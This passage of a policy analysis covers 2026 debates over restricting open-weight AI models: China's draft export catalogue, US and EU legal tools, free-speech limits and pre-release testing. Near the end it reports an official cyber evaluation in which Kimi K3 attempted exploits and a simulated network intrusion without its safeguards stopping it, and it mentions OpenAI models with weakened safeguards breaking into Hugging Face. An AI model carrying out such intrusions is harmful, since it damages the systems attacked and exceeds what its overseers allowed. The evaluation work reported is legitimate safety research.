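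Commercial motives account better for what happened in July and August. Bessent and Kratsios spoke of theft and sanctions in the week after a cheap competitor appeared, and Kratsios complained that Moonshot had copied American technology. The June order had also listed protecting intellectual property among its aims. This does not mean that the leading laboratories wrote the policy. An Axios source close to the administration said that they or their allies proposed curbs on open models every three to five months, and until July none had led to a formal change. The August framework then put the burden of testing on the leading laboratories and spared their open competitors. If business interests shaped the outcome, those of chipmakers, cloud providers and start-ups prevailed.

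There is less evidence that trade bargaining with Beijing motivated the policy. Washington released Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025 as part of a deal over magnets, as Lutnick openly said, but no official has described open-weight policy as part of such a deal. MacCarthy complained in August that the administration was giving up leverage before AI safety talks with China by not making safety tests a condition of access to the American market.

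Concern about competition with China was widespread but led to different policy positions. Bessent and Kratsios saw Kimi K3 as a reason to threaten Chinese companies. Sacks called the same model "concerning" and concluded that Washington should regulate American companies less.

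## China's policy on open-weight models, 2017 to December 2026

The Chinese government had encouraged the country's companies to publish the open-weight models that alarmed Washington in July 2026. On 16 October it proposed export controls that would cover the largest of these models. Under the draft, open releases would receive almost automatic approval, so the controls could be the start of a retreat from openness or only a way to keep the option of retreating later.

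### Why openness suited Beijing

Chinese leaders still use the phrase "open source and openness", which comes from the government's AI development plan of July 2017. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that its drafters could not have had today's models in mind, because the Google paper that led to large language models had appeared only days earlier. They meant sharing software and research across industries, and the phrase did not commit officials to letting companies publish the weights of powerful models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security".

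As Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek*, Chinese developers turned to open weights after two shocks in late 2022, the American chip controls and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. DeepSeek's open release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 then persuaded foreigners, and probably many Chinese officials, that China was not as far behind as they had thought.

Other companies saw commercial reasons to open their models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, which kept its main model closed in 2024. He said R1 changed his managers' minds because a company could become famous by giving a model away and then earn money from its API and partnerships. He also cited trust, saying that a Chinese company that is not open cannot get into the American market because "people just don't accept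 your API".

Openness also eased the shortage of chips, because companies that download a model's weights run it on their own hardware instead of the developer's. Webster thinks limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve their users and train their next models at the same time. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Chinese chipmakers benefit from published weights too, since they can adapt their products to popular models directly.

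The state had its own security reasons to favor open weights. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its owner could still stop the service.

Foreign adoption of Chinese open models gave Beijing something to lose. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of these models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen. By November 2026 China's industry ministry counted more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer can download a model many times.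 On OpenRouter, where traffic is better evidence of use, Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the week of 9 to 15 November and had led the platform for 29 weeks.

Officials also seem to have thought the risks tolerable. Webster doubts that they fear dissidents using open models, because the most capable ones can require hardware worth millions of dollars and the state closely monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to spread the results. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that only the United States had enough computing power to threaten China with such models, and that it already had better ones. This argument suits a company that publishes weights, and it will get weaker as computing becomes cheaper.

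China's policy let companies publish model weights, but some had commercial reasons not to. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max, one of its strongest models, to sell access through an API. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about API revenue.

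### The export catalogue

In October 2026, Beijing chose to use the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the commerce ministry first issued in 2001 and revised in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. Companies may not export technologies in the prohibited part, and they need a licence to export those in the restricted part. They may freely export all other technologies as long as they register the contract, as the ministry's spokesperson explained in July 2025.

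Getting an export licence can be slow. Under regulations from 2001, officials have 30 working days to review an application, and the company may not begin substantive negotiations with a foreign customer until they approve it. The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists broad grounds for control, including national security, the public interest and public morality.

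The ministries also remove entries. In July 2025 they dropped three on construction and restricted a technology for making battery materials, a field in which CSET thinks China is confident it leads the world.

The 2020 revision shows how Beijing can use the catalogue in a dispute. On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later the Chinese ministries restricted exports of technology for "personalised information push services based on data analysis". The entry described the kind of algorithm that chooses which videos a TikTok user sees, though it did not name the app. ByteDance now needed a Chinese licence to sell the algorithm, the most valuable part of the business, which gave Beijing a veto over the deal. No sale went through that year.

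### Proposals and talks, March to August 2026

Well before the ministries published anything, Chinese experts proposed ways to decide what to control. In March 2026 a team led by Peng Xianke of the Chinese Academy of Engineering's strategy institute scored 63 technologies for strategic sensitivity and global competitiveness and sorted them into three tiers. The team borrowed partly from American practice, according to Record China's *Countering the U.S., Chinese Think Tank Publishes List of 63 Export-Controlled Technologies* (2026). The top tier included small AI computers and solar cells, and solar cells reappeared in the October draft. Peng called the work exploratory research, not government policy.

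Lawyers focused on open models. At a roundtable that a court of the Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not release core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to ban the publication of any weights that could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems.

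Chinese officials began closed-door talks with companies in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. In the same month Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 7 July Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered existing and unreleased models, both open-weight and closed. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials might make the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law, and might restrict funding for AI start-ups. Officials had not decided on any of these measures.

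Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The first of his four points included a call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. Even so, some observers concluded from the first point that China was committing itself further to open weights.

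Webster reads the speech as evidence of a tension the leadership had not resolved. This is more convincing than treating one sentence as a decision, because Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014. Xi also had reason to emphasise sharing AI at this conference, where 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. China offers developing countries access to AI through the organization, and a speech about withholding models would have undermined it.

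Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 ten days later. As Webster notes, the government could have stopped it, so officials evidently did not consider the release an unacceptable risk. On the day of the release, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the idea of tiered controls to a national audience.

### What Announcement 48 would control

The commerce and science ministries published their draft on 16 October as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of 14 of them and restrict exports of the other 26.

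Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the annex item by item. The table covers the main AI entries, based on that account, the ministry's examples and press reports.

| AI technology | Proposed status | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited | Use of the data |
| Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | High performance |
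| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | Not reported |
| The largest or most capable models | Restricted | 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking |
| Models trained on "important data" | Restricted | Use of the data, whatever the model's size |
| Advanced agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision | Restricted | 20-step tasks, 60 agents at once, 200 tools |
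| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | Not reported |
| AI chip design | Restricted | Circuits of 14 nanometres or smaller |
| Technology for large computing clusters | Restricted | More than 10,000 accelerator cards |

Chinese law defines core data as data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests. Important data is the next category down.

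The annex restricts any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers to report to the government at the same computing threshold. Accounts of the size limits differed. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentioned only the parameter count in its summary, and *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gave the computing threshold as "1026" operations because the exponent had lost its formatting.

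The annex calls the level set by the ranking test "globally leading", so the entry is aimed at the open models that have won China users abroad. That level rises as the technology improves, so a model could drop out of the restricted group within months as others overtook it. A small, efficient model could be restricted if it performed well enough. The test makes planning harder, because a company cannot be sure of its model's status until it is ready to release it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, well above the second limit.

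The restrictions depend as much on how a model leaves China as on how powerful it is, and the ministry distinguishes several routes in its questions and answers on the draft.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model abroad through an API, app, website or online software service | No export licence |
| Has already published the technology through open source or academic papers | Outside the catalogue |
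| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |
| Exports prohibited technology | Not allowed |

The ministry said the automatic licence would be approved practically on filing. The ministry offers the same treatment for chips that Chinese companies have made abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. It also promised further help for exports to members of the new cooperation organisation, which would let Beijing reward its partners.

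A company would need more permission to install a restricted model for one foreign bank than to publish the weights for everyone, including that bank. This would make no sense as a way to keep the largest models out of foreign hands. The American encryption rule of 2000 similarly required exporters to get a licence for some sales to foreign governments but let them post free source code online after a single notice. Officials can examine a private installation because it has a contract and a customer, but nobody can decide who downloads a public file.

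The exclusion of APIs also contrasts with Washington's decision in June to cut foreigners off from a hosted service. Beijing's draft covers transfers of technology out of China, and API customers do not receive the weights. Because it excludes APIs, the draft does not restrict distillation.

For open-weight models, the prohibited entries are more serious than the licence requirement, because the automatic licence covers only restricted technology and companies may not export prohibited technology at all. A general model that is good at programming can often write malicious code too, so officials could argue that releasing it exports a banned technology. The ministry said most entries have specific technical limits, but accounts of the annex do not include one for malicious code. Companies will want the final text to clarify this.

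### Registration and the releases that followed

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue enters into force, companies must register on a ministry website before exporting any listed technology. The requirement also applies to exports already under way. It covers sales of the technology, licences to use it abroad and any change that gives it a foreign owner or controller, and officials can add other cases.

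Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The form has fields for the recipient, the destination and the expected value of the deal. These suit a contract better than an open release, which has no particular recipient.

At least one company nevertheless registered such a release. On 23 October MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. The evening before, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions, so that post is the only evidence that DeepSeek registered.

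The word "rights" is odd because registration is not a licence, and a company that registers should not need to obtain anything. The wording may be loose, or it may reflect how companies and officials understand the procedure in practice. If it does reflect practice, the ministry could already hold up a release by processing a form slowly. No company has publicly reported a refusal or a delay.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was one of several open models released after the draft. By 21 November Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily called the world's largest open model by number of parameters. The previous largest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion, so K3.1 Pro is almost certainly also above the draft's limit. Meituan, the food delivery company, released LongCat-2.5 in November. In June it had released a trillion-parameter model that it trained and ran entirely on Chinese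 chips.

The comment period closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries had apparently not published a final catalogue, so companies still had to register but did not yet need the new licences. The delay is normal, as the previous two revisions took about twelve and six months to go from draft to final text.

### What prompted the draft

The ministry presented the revision as routine work not directed at any country. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) defended it in the same terms, arguing that China used to import most of its technology and is now a significant exporter. The solar and biomedical entries support this explanation, since they are unrelated to language models. But the ministries had last revised the catalogue only 15 months earlier, and they attached an immediate registration duty to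 this draft.

The most plausible trigger for the AI entries is Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. According to AsiaOne, the model's capabilities made Beijing worry about cyberattacks, and the ministry's first example of a danger was malicious code that could be used against infrastructure and defence systems. The May roundtable and the talks with companies followed within two months. The American controls of June may have added to the pressure, or at least made Chinese controls easier to justify, since the ministry pointed out that all major economies had them. No official has named a trigger, and the growing capability of Chinese models would have created pressure for controls even without Mythos.

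Companies seem to have influenced the draft. The ministry said it had listened to the main ones beforehand, and the draft is much milder than the options Reuters reported in July. The controls exclude overseas access through APIs, which Alibaba and others sell. The draft does not mention the National Security Law or funding for start-ups. It keeps Chen's idea of tiers but offers an automatic licence for frontier open models instead of the security assessment he wanted.

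### A first step to closure or a power held in reserve

The argument that China is moving toward closure starts with the default rule for publishing models. Until October, a Chinese company could publish a model of any size without an export licence. If the ministries adopt the draft, it will need a licence for the largest and best models, even if officials grant it automatically. That would be a reversal on paper, if a reversal means requiring permission where none was needed before.

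The concession is also easier to withdraw than a legal right would be, because the ministries that wrote it can revise the catalogue again, as they did in 2020, two weeks after Trump's order on TikTok. By the time of any new revision, they will have registration records of which companies planned to release what. In the earlier count of shocks, governments that restricted quickly nearly always had an instrument like this ready.

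Beijing's actions since the draft point the other way. Officials let Moonshot publish a model above the proposed limit, and at least one other company has registered an open release. Gradient Flow suggested in July that the first real signal would be how Chinese laboratories released their next models, and those releases show no shift away from openness. The reasons for openness also remain. Chinese developers are still short of chips, the cooperation organisation needs something to offer its members, and the overseas edition of People's Daily reported in September that a growing number of foreign companies are building products on Chinese weights.

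Official praise describes current policy but does little to bind the leadership. The government's annual work report praised its tolerant treatment of internet platforms less than six months before regulators stopped Ant's share sale. *People's Daily* celebrated the success of open models six days after the comment period ended, but this is weaker evidence of lasting support than it looks.

The evidence so far fits better with the idea that Beijing is holding this power in reserve. It could have stopped open releases in October by leaving out the automatic licence, but it included one. Beijing could still stop releases later, and already having the power would make that easier. Because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are all in China, officials could refuse a licence while the weights were still on the company's own servers, which Washington could not do with Kimi K3.

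## How a state could restrict open-weight models

The US government has no licensing requirement for model releases like the one China has drafted, so it would have to create one or adapt tools designed for other purposes. Any of these tools would work by giving an order to a person or company, and its effect would depend on whether the government can find them, has legal power over them, and acts while they still control the weights.

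### A licence before release

Under a licensing system, a developer would have to convince a regulator that a model was safe enough before publishing it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares this with the approval of aircraft, new drugs and nuclear reactors. Licensing could stop any developer that the state can fine or prosecute, and it would act before publication, after which a refusal would achieve nothing. It could not stop a foreign developer or someone who stole a model, and it would not cover models below the law's threshold. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* notes that people make sexual images of children, and of adults who have not consented, with models well below 10 billion parameters, the minimum in its definition of a dual-use foundation model.

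American officials would probably need a new law to restrict open-weight models. The Supreme Court expects agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for any action of great economic and political significance, and Mark and Scher conclude that an agency could not license models without new legislation. They also worry that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

### Export controls and published information

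The Commerce Department can already impose export controls by letter, as it did in June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the legal authority for that letter to a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation that lets officials require a licence for specific exports. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and receives a reply.

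Sending the weights themselves abroad is much more clearly an export. But the export regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. The rule's examples include public libraries, open conferences and unlimited distribution, which covers posting a file on a public website. As in China's draft, sending weights to one foreign customer could therefore require more permission than posting them publicly.

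The Bureau of Industry and Security's abandoned diffusion rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), tied its exemption for open weights to this definition of "published", according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule also covered some weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. This provision could have affected a Chinese developer, but only one that kept its model closed.

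The government could get around the exemption for published material in two ways. First, it could send the developer a letter restricting the weights before they are released. The letter might be binding because the weights would not yet be public, but the developer would reply that the exemption exists to protect the act of publishing. Washington has not yet tried this on an open model. Second, the government could rewrite the exemption, which is a regulation and already has exceptions. One covers certain encryption software, and another covers computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even if they are on the open internet. The gun exception is a close precedent for weights because it singles out files for what a machine can do with them. But changing the rule would not retrieve any copies, and it would invite a lawsuit over free speech.

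The 2018 Act also requires officials to consider whether a control on an emerging technology would work, taking into account the technology's development abroad, the control's effect on American development, and how far the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, thinks many controls on AI software would fail this test, and that this is why agencies have imposed so few. An essay in Just Security likewise predicts that controls on open models would be porous, and recommends instead that developers decide how to release each model based on its risk.

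### Tools aimed at foreign models

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and software for its next model, and might deter banks and business partners. Americans could still download Kimi K3, because the list restricts exports, not imports. Treasury sanctions would go further, since they can freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it.

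**Import and transaction rules** govern what Americans receive. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit them from acquiring or using information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control. In 2024 the department used it to ban the sale of antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. The department could use the same power to bar American companies from hosting or installing Chinese models. However, Kaspersky's software depended on regular updates from the company, whereas a downloaded model needs no further contact with its maker. The order also requires that a foreign party have a legal interest in the technology, and lawyers could dispute whether a Chinese company still has one in a file it has given away.

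The order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which courts have recently read narrowly. In February, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs (NAAG, 2026). A ban on transactions is closer to the Act's original purpose and may well survive. But the Act also protects the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that protection to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress had to pass a separate law in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld.

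**A ban on hosting** would require American cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to remove a model. This would deter casual users, who want a convenient download or a ready-made service. Others could still get the file from foreign sites or peer-to-peer networks, in which users send pieces of it directly to one another.

**A ban on business use** would mainly affect companies that have lawyers and auditors. It would do little against criminals, as Anthropic objected in July. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes legitimate users who would lose out. Some work with classified or legally privileged material that cannot leave their own computers, and others run authorised security tests that commercial models often refuse to help with. Officials would also have to decide how much a company must alter a Chinese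 model before it counts as a new one.

**A procurement ban** is the easiest restriction to adopt because the government is only choosing its own suppliers, but its effects can spread through contractors. In 2018, Congress barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, so firms that wanted government business had to check their own networks.

### Chips and distillation

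Mishcon de Reya argues that controlling computing power is the only realistic way to enforce AI export controls, since chips are scarce and physically traceable while software costs almost nothing to copy. Chip controls can slow only the training of future models, whether or not the developer plans to publish them, and Chinese chips like those Meituan used are gradually weakening the controls.

Limits on distillation would work through the companies that sell access to closed models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that these companies are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. The state could add penalties, but the law on distillation is weak. According to Mishcon de Reya, copyright, trade secrecy and unfair competition law all fit distillation badly. Breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, but a contract does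 not bind someone who never accepted the terms, such as a developer who buys the answers from a third party. The firm also finds it awkward for AI companies to object to distillation when they have faced lawsuits for training on pirated books.

Even perfect enforcement would have a limited effect. By Anthropic's own account, distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but cannot give them equal or better models.

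### The free speech argument

Any American restriction on publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

1. Publishing computer code can be a form of speech.
2. Weights deserve the same protection as code.
3. Requiring a licence to publish them is therefore a prior restraint.
4. The government cannot meet the strict conditions under which courts allow prior restraints.

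Courts have largely accepted that code can be speech. The Ninth Circuit said so in Bernstein's encryption case but later withdrew the opinion, and two other appeals courts agreed in 2000 and 2001.

Most of the dispute is about whether weights are like source code. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that they are not, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights mostly tell a machine what to do. Even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of numbers and see what they mean. Weights are closer to object code, the 0s and 1s that a computer runs, which the Ninth Circuit expressly left out of its ruling. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which is not speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.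 Mark and Scher agree about weights, though they think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss.

The First Amendment could protect weights even though nobody can read them. It protects films, and a digital film is also a long list of numbers that makes no sense without a machine. The better arguments for protecting weights therefore concern what a model produces. One essay in Lawfare describes language models as "pure speech". Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on the public's right to receive information from any source and on a company's right to make editorial choices about training data and guardrails. The right to receive information matters for Chinese models because the Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans may receive foreign propaganda without having to ask for it.

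Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's answers are not communication between people. For example, ChatGPT might call Paul the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, but notes that most people use hosted models and do not need the weights. This argument would be weaker if the government also restricted hosted models, as it did in June.

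A licence requirement can be constitutional even if weights are speech. To ban publication outright, the government must prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher list four safeguards for a licensing system: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged lacked several of these safeguards.

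Courts would be stricter if the licence depended on the content a model can produce, such as information about biological weapons. The rule would have to be narrow and serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

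A court order against publication can become useless once the information appears elsewhere. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building the safeguards into any licence either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for federal regulation after a series of Supreme Court rulings. A licence with published standards, deadlines and appeals would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. A private letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be much more vulnerable if officials used it to stop a company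 from publishing weights.

### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open models. Open developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU do not need a representative there. They must all still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemptions, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets others use, change and share the model.

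This relief does not apply to the largest models. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in China's draft catalogue. Meyer and Tsang's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* had already identified the 10^25 threshold as the EU's focus in 2024. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the weights are published, because published weights alone do not reveal whether a model is dangerous. The Act's preamble adds that complying may be harder after an open release.

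Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, although a developer cannot take back weights it has published. A company that refuses any of these demands faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

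### One model, three publishers

Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is good at breaking into computer systems, and its weights appear on Hugging Face. The publisher could be an American company, a Chinese company, or someone who stole the weights and uploaded them anonymously. Something similar happened in 2023, when an unknown person put the weights of Meta's first Llama model on a peer-to-peer network after Meta gave researchers access to it.

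| Tool | American company | Chinese company | Anonymous uploader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Yes, if Congress creates one | Only a Chinese licence | No |
| US export controls | Perhaps, before the upload | No | Prosecution, if identified |
| Entity List | Intended for foreign organisations | Limits supplies for its next model | Nobody to list |
| Import and transaction rules | No | Reach American hosts and users | Only if the model is provably foreign |
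| Hosting and procurement bans | Reach American hosts and agencies | Same | Same |
| Chip controls | No | Slow its next model | No |
| Limits on distillation | Could slow its next model | Could slow its next model | No |
| EU order to withdraw | Yes, backed by fines | Yes, if it values the European market | No developer to order |

The US government can easily act against an American company until the company uploads its model's weights. After that, the main remaining threat to the company is a lawsuit from victims, and Mishcon de Reya points out that there is no precedent for holding a developer liable for an attack that its open model made possible.

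When a Chinese company releases a model's weights, as with Kimi K3, Washington can only limit the consequences. Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the products around them, an approach that *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares to Huawei's in telecoms. Those sales give foreign governments some influence, because a company that wants European or American customers for its cloud services could lose them.

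None of these tools does much about someone who uploads stolen weights anonymously. Hugging Face could delete the file, and the police might eventually find the thief, but better security at the developer would have helped most.

### Testing before release

A developer's last chance to prevent harm comes before publication, so several proposals focus on that stage. In July, Anthropic proposed compulsory tests for both open and closed models. The tests would check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether it has alignment problems, meaning a tendency to act against its makers' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic points to research that might make open-weight models safer, so a bad result would not necessarily block a release permanently. Mark and Scher describe a stricter system in which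 regulators could also stop a developer from training a model or offering it through an API.

Critics object that such tests would favour closed developers. David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Mishcon de Reya says a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team, but thinks the right answer is to exempt less capable models, provided that the AI companies do not set the threshold alone.

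The exemption covers the cost of testing but not the different consequences of failing. Adding a filter can fix a closed model that fails, but not an open one. This difference would be unfair only if both models were equally dangerous, and the open model is more dangerous because users can remove its safeguards.

Mishcon de Reya raises a different objection, that withholding weights does very little against anyone who can train a model or steal one. It cites the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for a test and took about ten days to notice the problem.

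This is a good argument against relying on closed weights, but a weaker one against testing. The firm accepts that restricting weights makes attacks harder for less skilled attackers, who are the most likely to need help from a free model. A government could also test closed models before they run with their safeguards lowered, though Washington's August framework covers only models about to be released.

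Foreign models are harder to restrict. Anthropic concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. It thinks global testing may be possible for biological weapons, because they threaten China too. Without such an agreement, an American test that blocked an open model could help only until a developer abroad published an equally capable one.

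## Signals that would make restrictions on open-weight models more likely

A government cannot recall weights once a developer has published them, so it has to act on warnings. The table ranks seven possible warnings by how well the evidence supports them and shows where each matters most. The ranking is based on a dozen past shocks and less than a year of intensive AI policy, so one more case could easily change the order of the warnings in the middle.

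| Rank | Signal | Where it matters most | Support from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An instrument already in force | Beijing, Brussels, Washington | Every quick restriction had one |
| 2 | Official tests that find dangerous ability | Brussels, Washington | Bird flu papers in 2011 and Fable 5 in 2026, with several counterexamples |
| 3 | A move by the rival power | Beijing, Washington | TikTok in 2020 and probably DeepSeek in 2025 |
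| 4 | A harmful incident traced to an open model | All three | One restriction after five comparable shocks |
| 5 | A narrower gap between open and closed models | Washington | A slow pressure, never a trigger |
| 6 | A change in official vocabulary | Beijing | Early in one case, late in another |
| 7 | Losses to domestic AI firms | Washington | Past losses mostly led to looser rules |

### An instrument already in force

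Officials can use an existing legal power within days, before opponents organise, but they often miss their chance if they need a new law. All four quick restrictions in the earlier count relied on existing powers or an existing advisory board, and the June order against Anthropic required only a single letter.

By this measure, the Chinese government is the closest to being able to restrict open models. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, and the ministries have drafted a licence for the largest models. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The US government's letters might stop an American developer from publishing a model, but they give it no power over Moonshot or Z.ai.

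Knowing that a government has a power does little to predict when it will use it. Officials could have cut off research funding after the mousepox and poliovirus papers but did not. Small changes in how a power is written or applied are more informative. In China, these would include a final catalogue without the automatic licence for open releases, or a company reporting that the ministry had delayed its registration. In the United States, the Commerce Department might propose narrowing the export exemption for published software. In Europe, the Commission might open a formal evaluation of an open-weight model.

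### Official tests that find dangerous ability

A test can show that a model is dangerous before anyone gets hurt and give officials a document to cite. Experts advised withholding the two bird flu papers after reviewing the manuscripts, and the controls on Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers. But the papers on mousepox, poliovirus and the 1918 influenza virus also demonstrated dangerous abilities, and no government restricted research because of them.

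The best-known official test of an open model is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

In one test, models had to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target's computer. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

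The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI applied the result only to small, weakly defended organisations.

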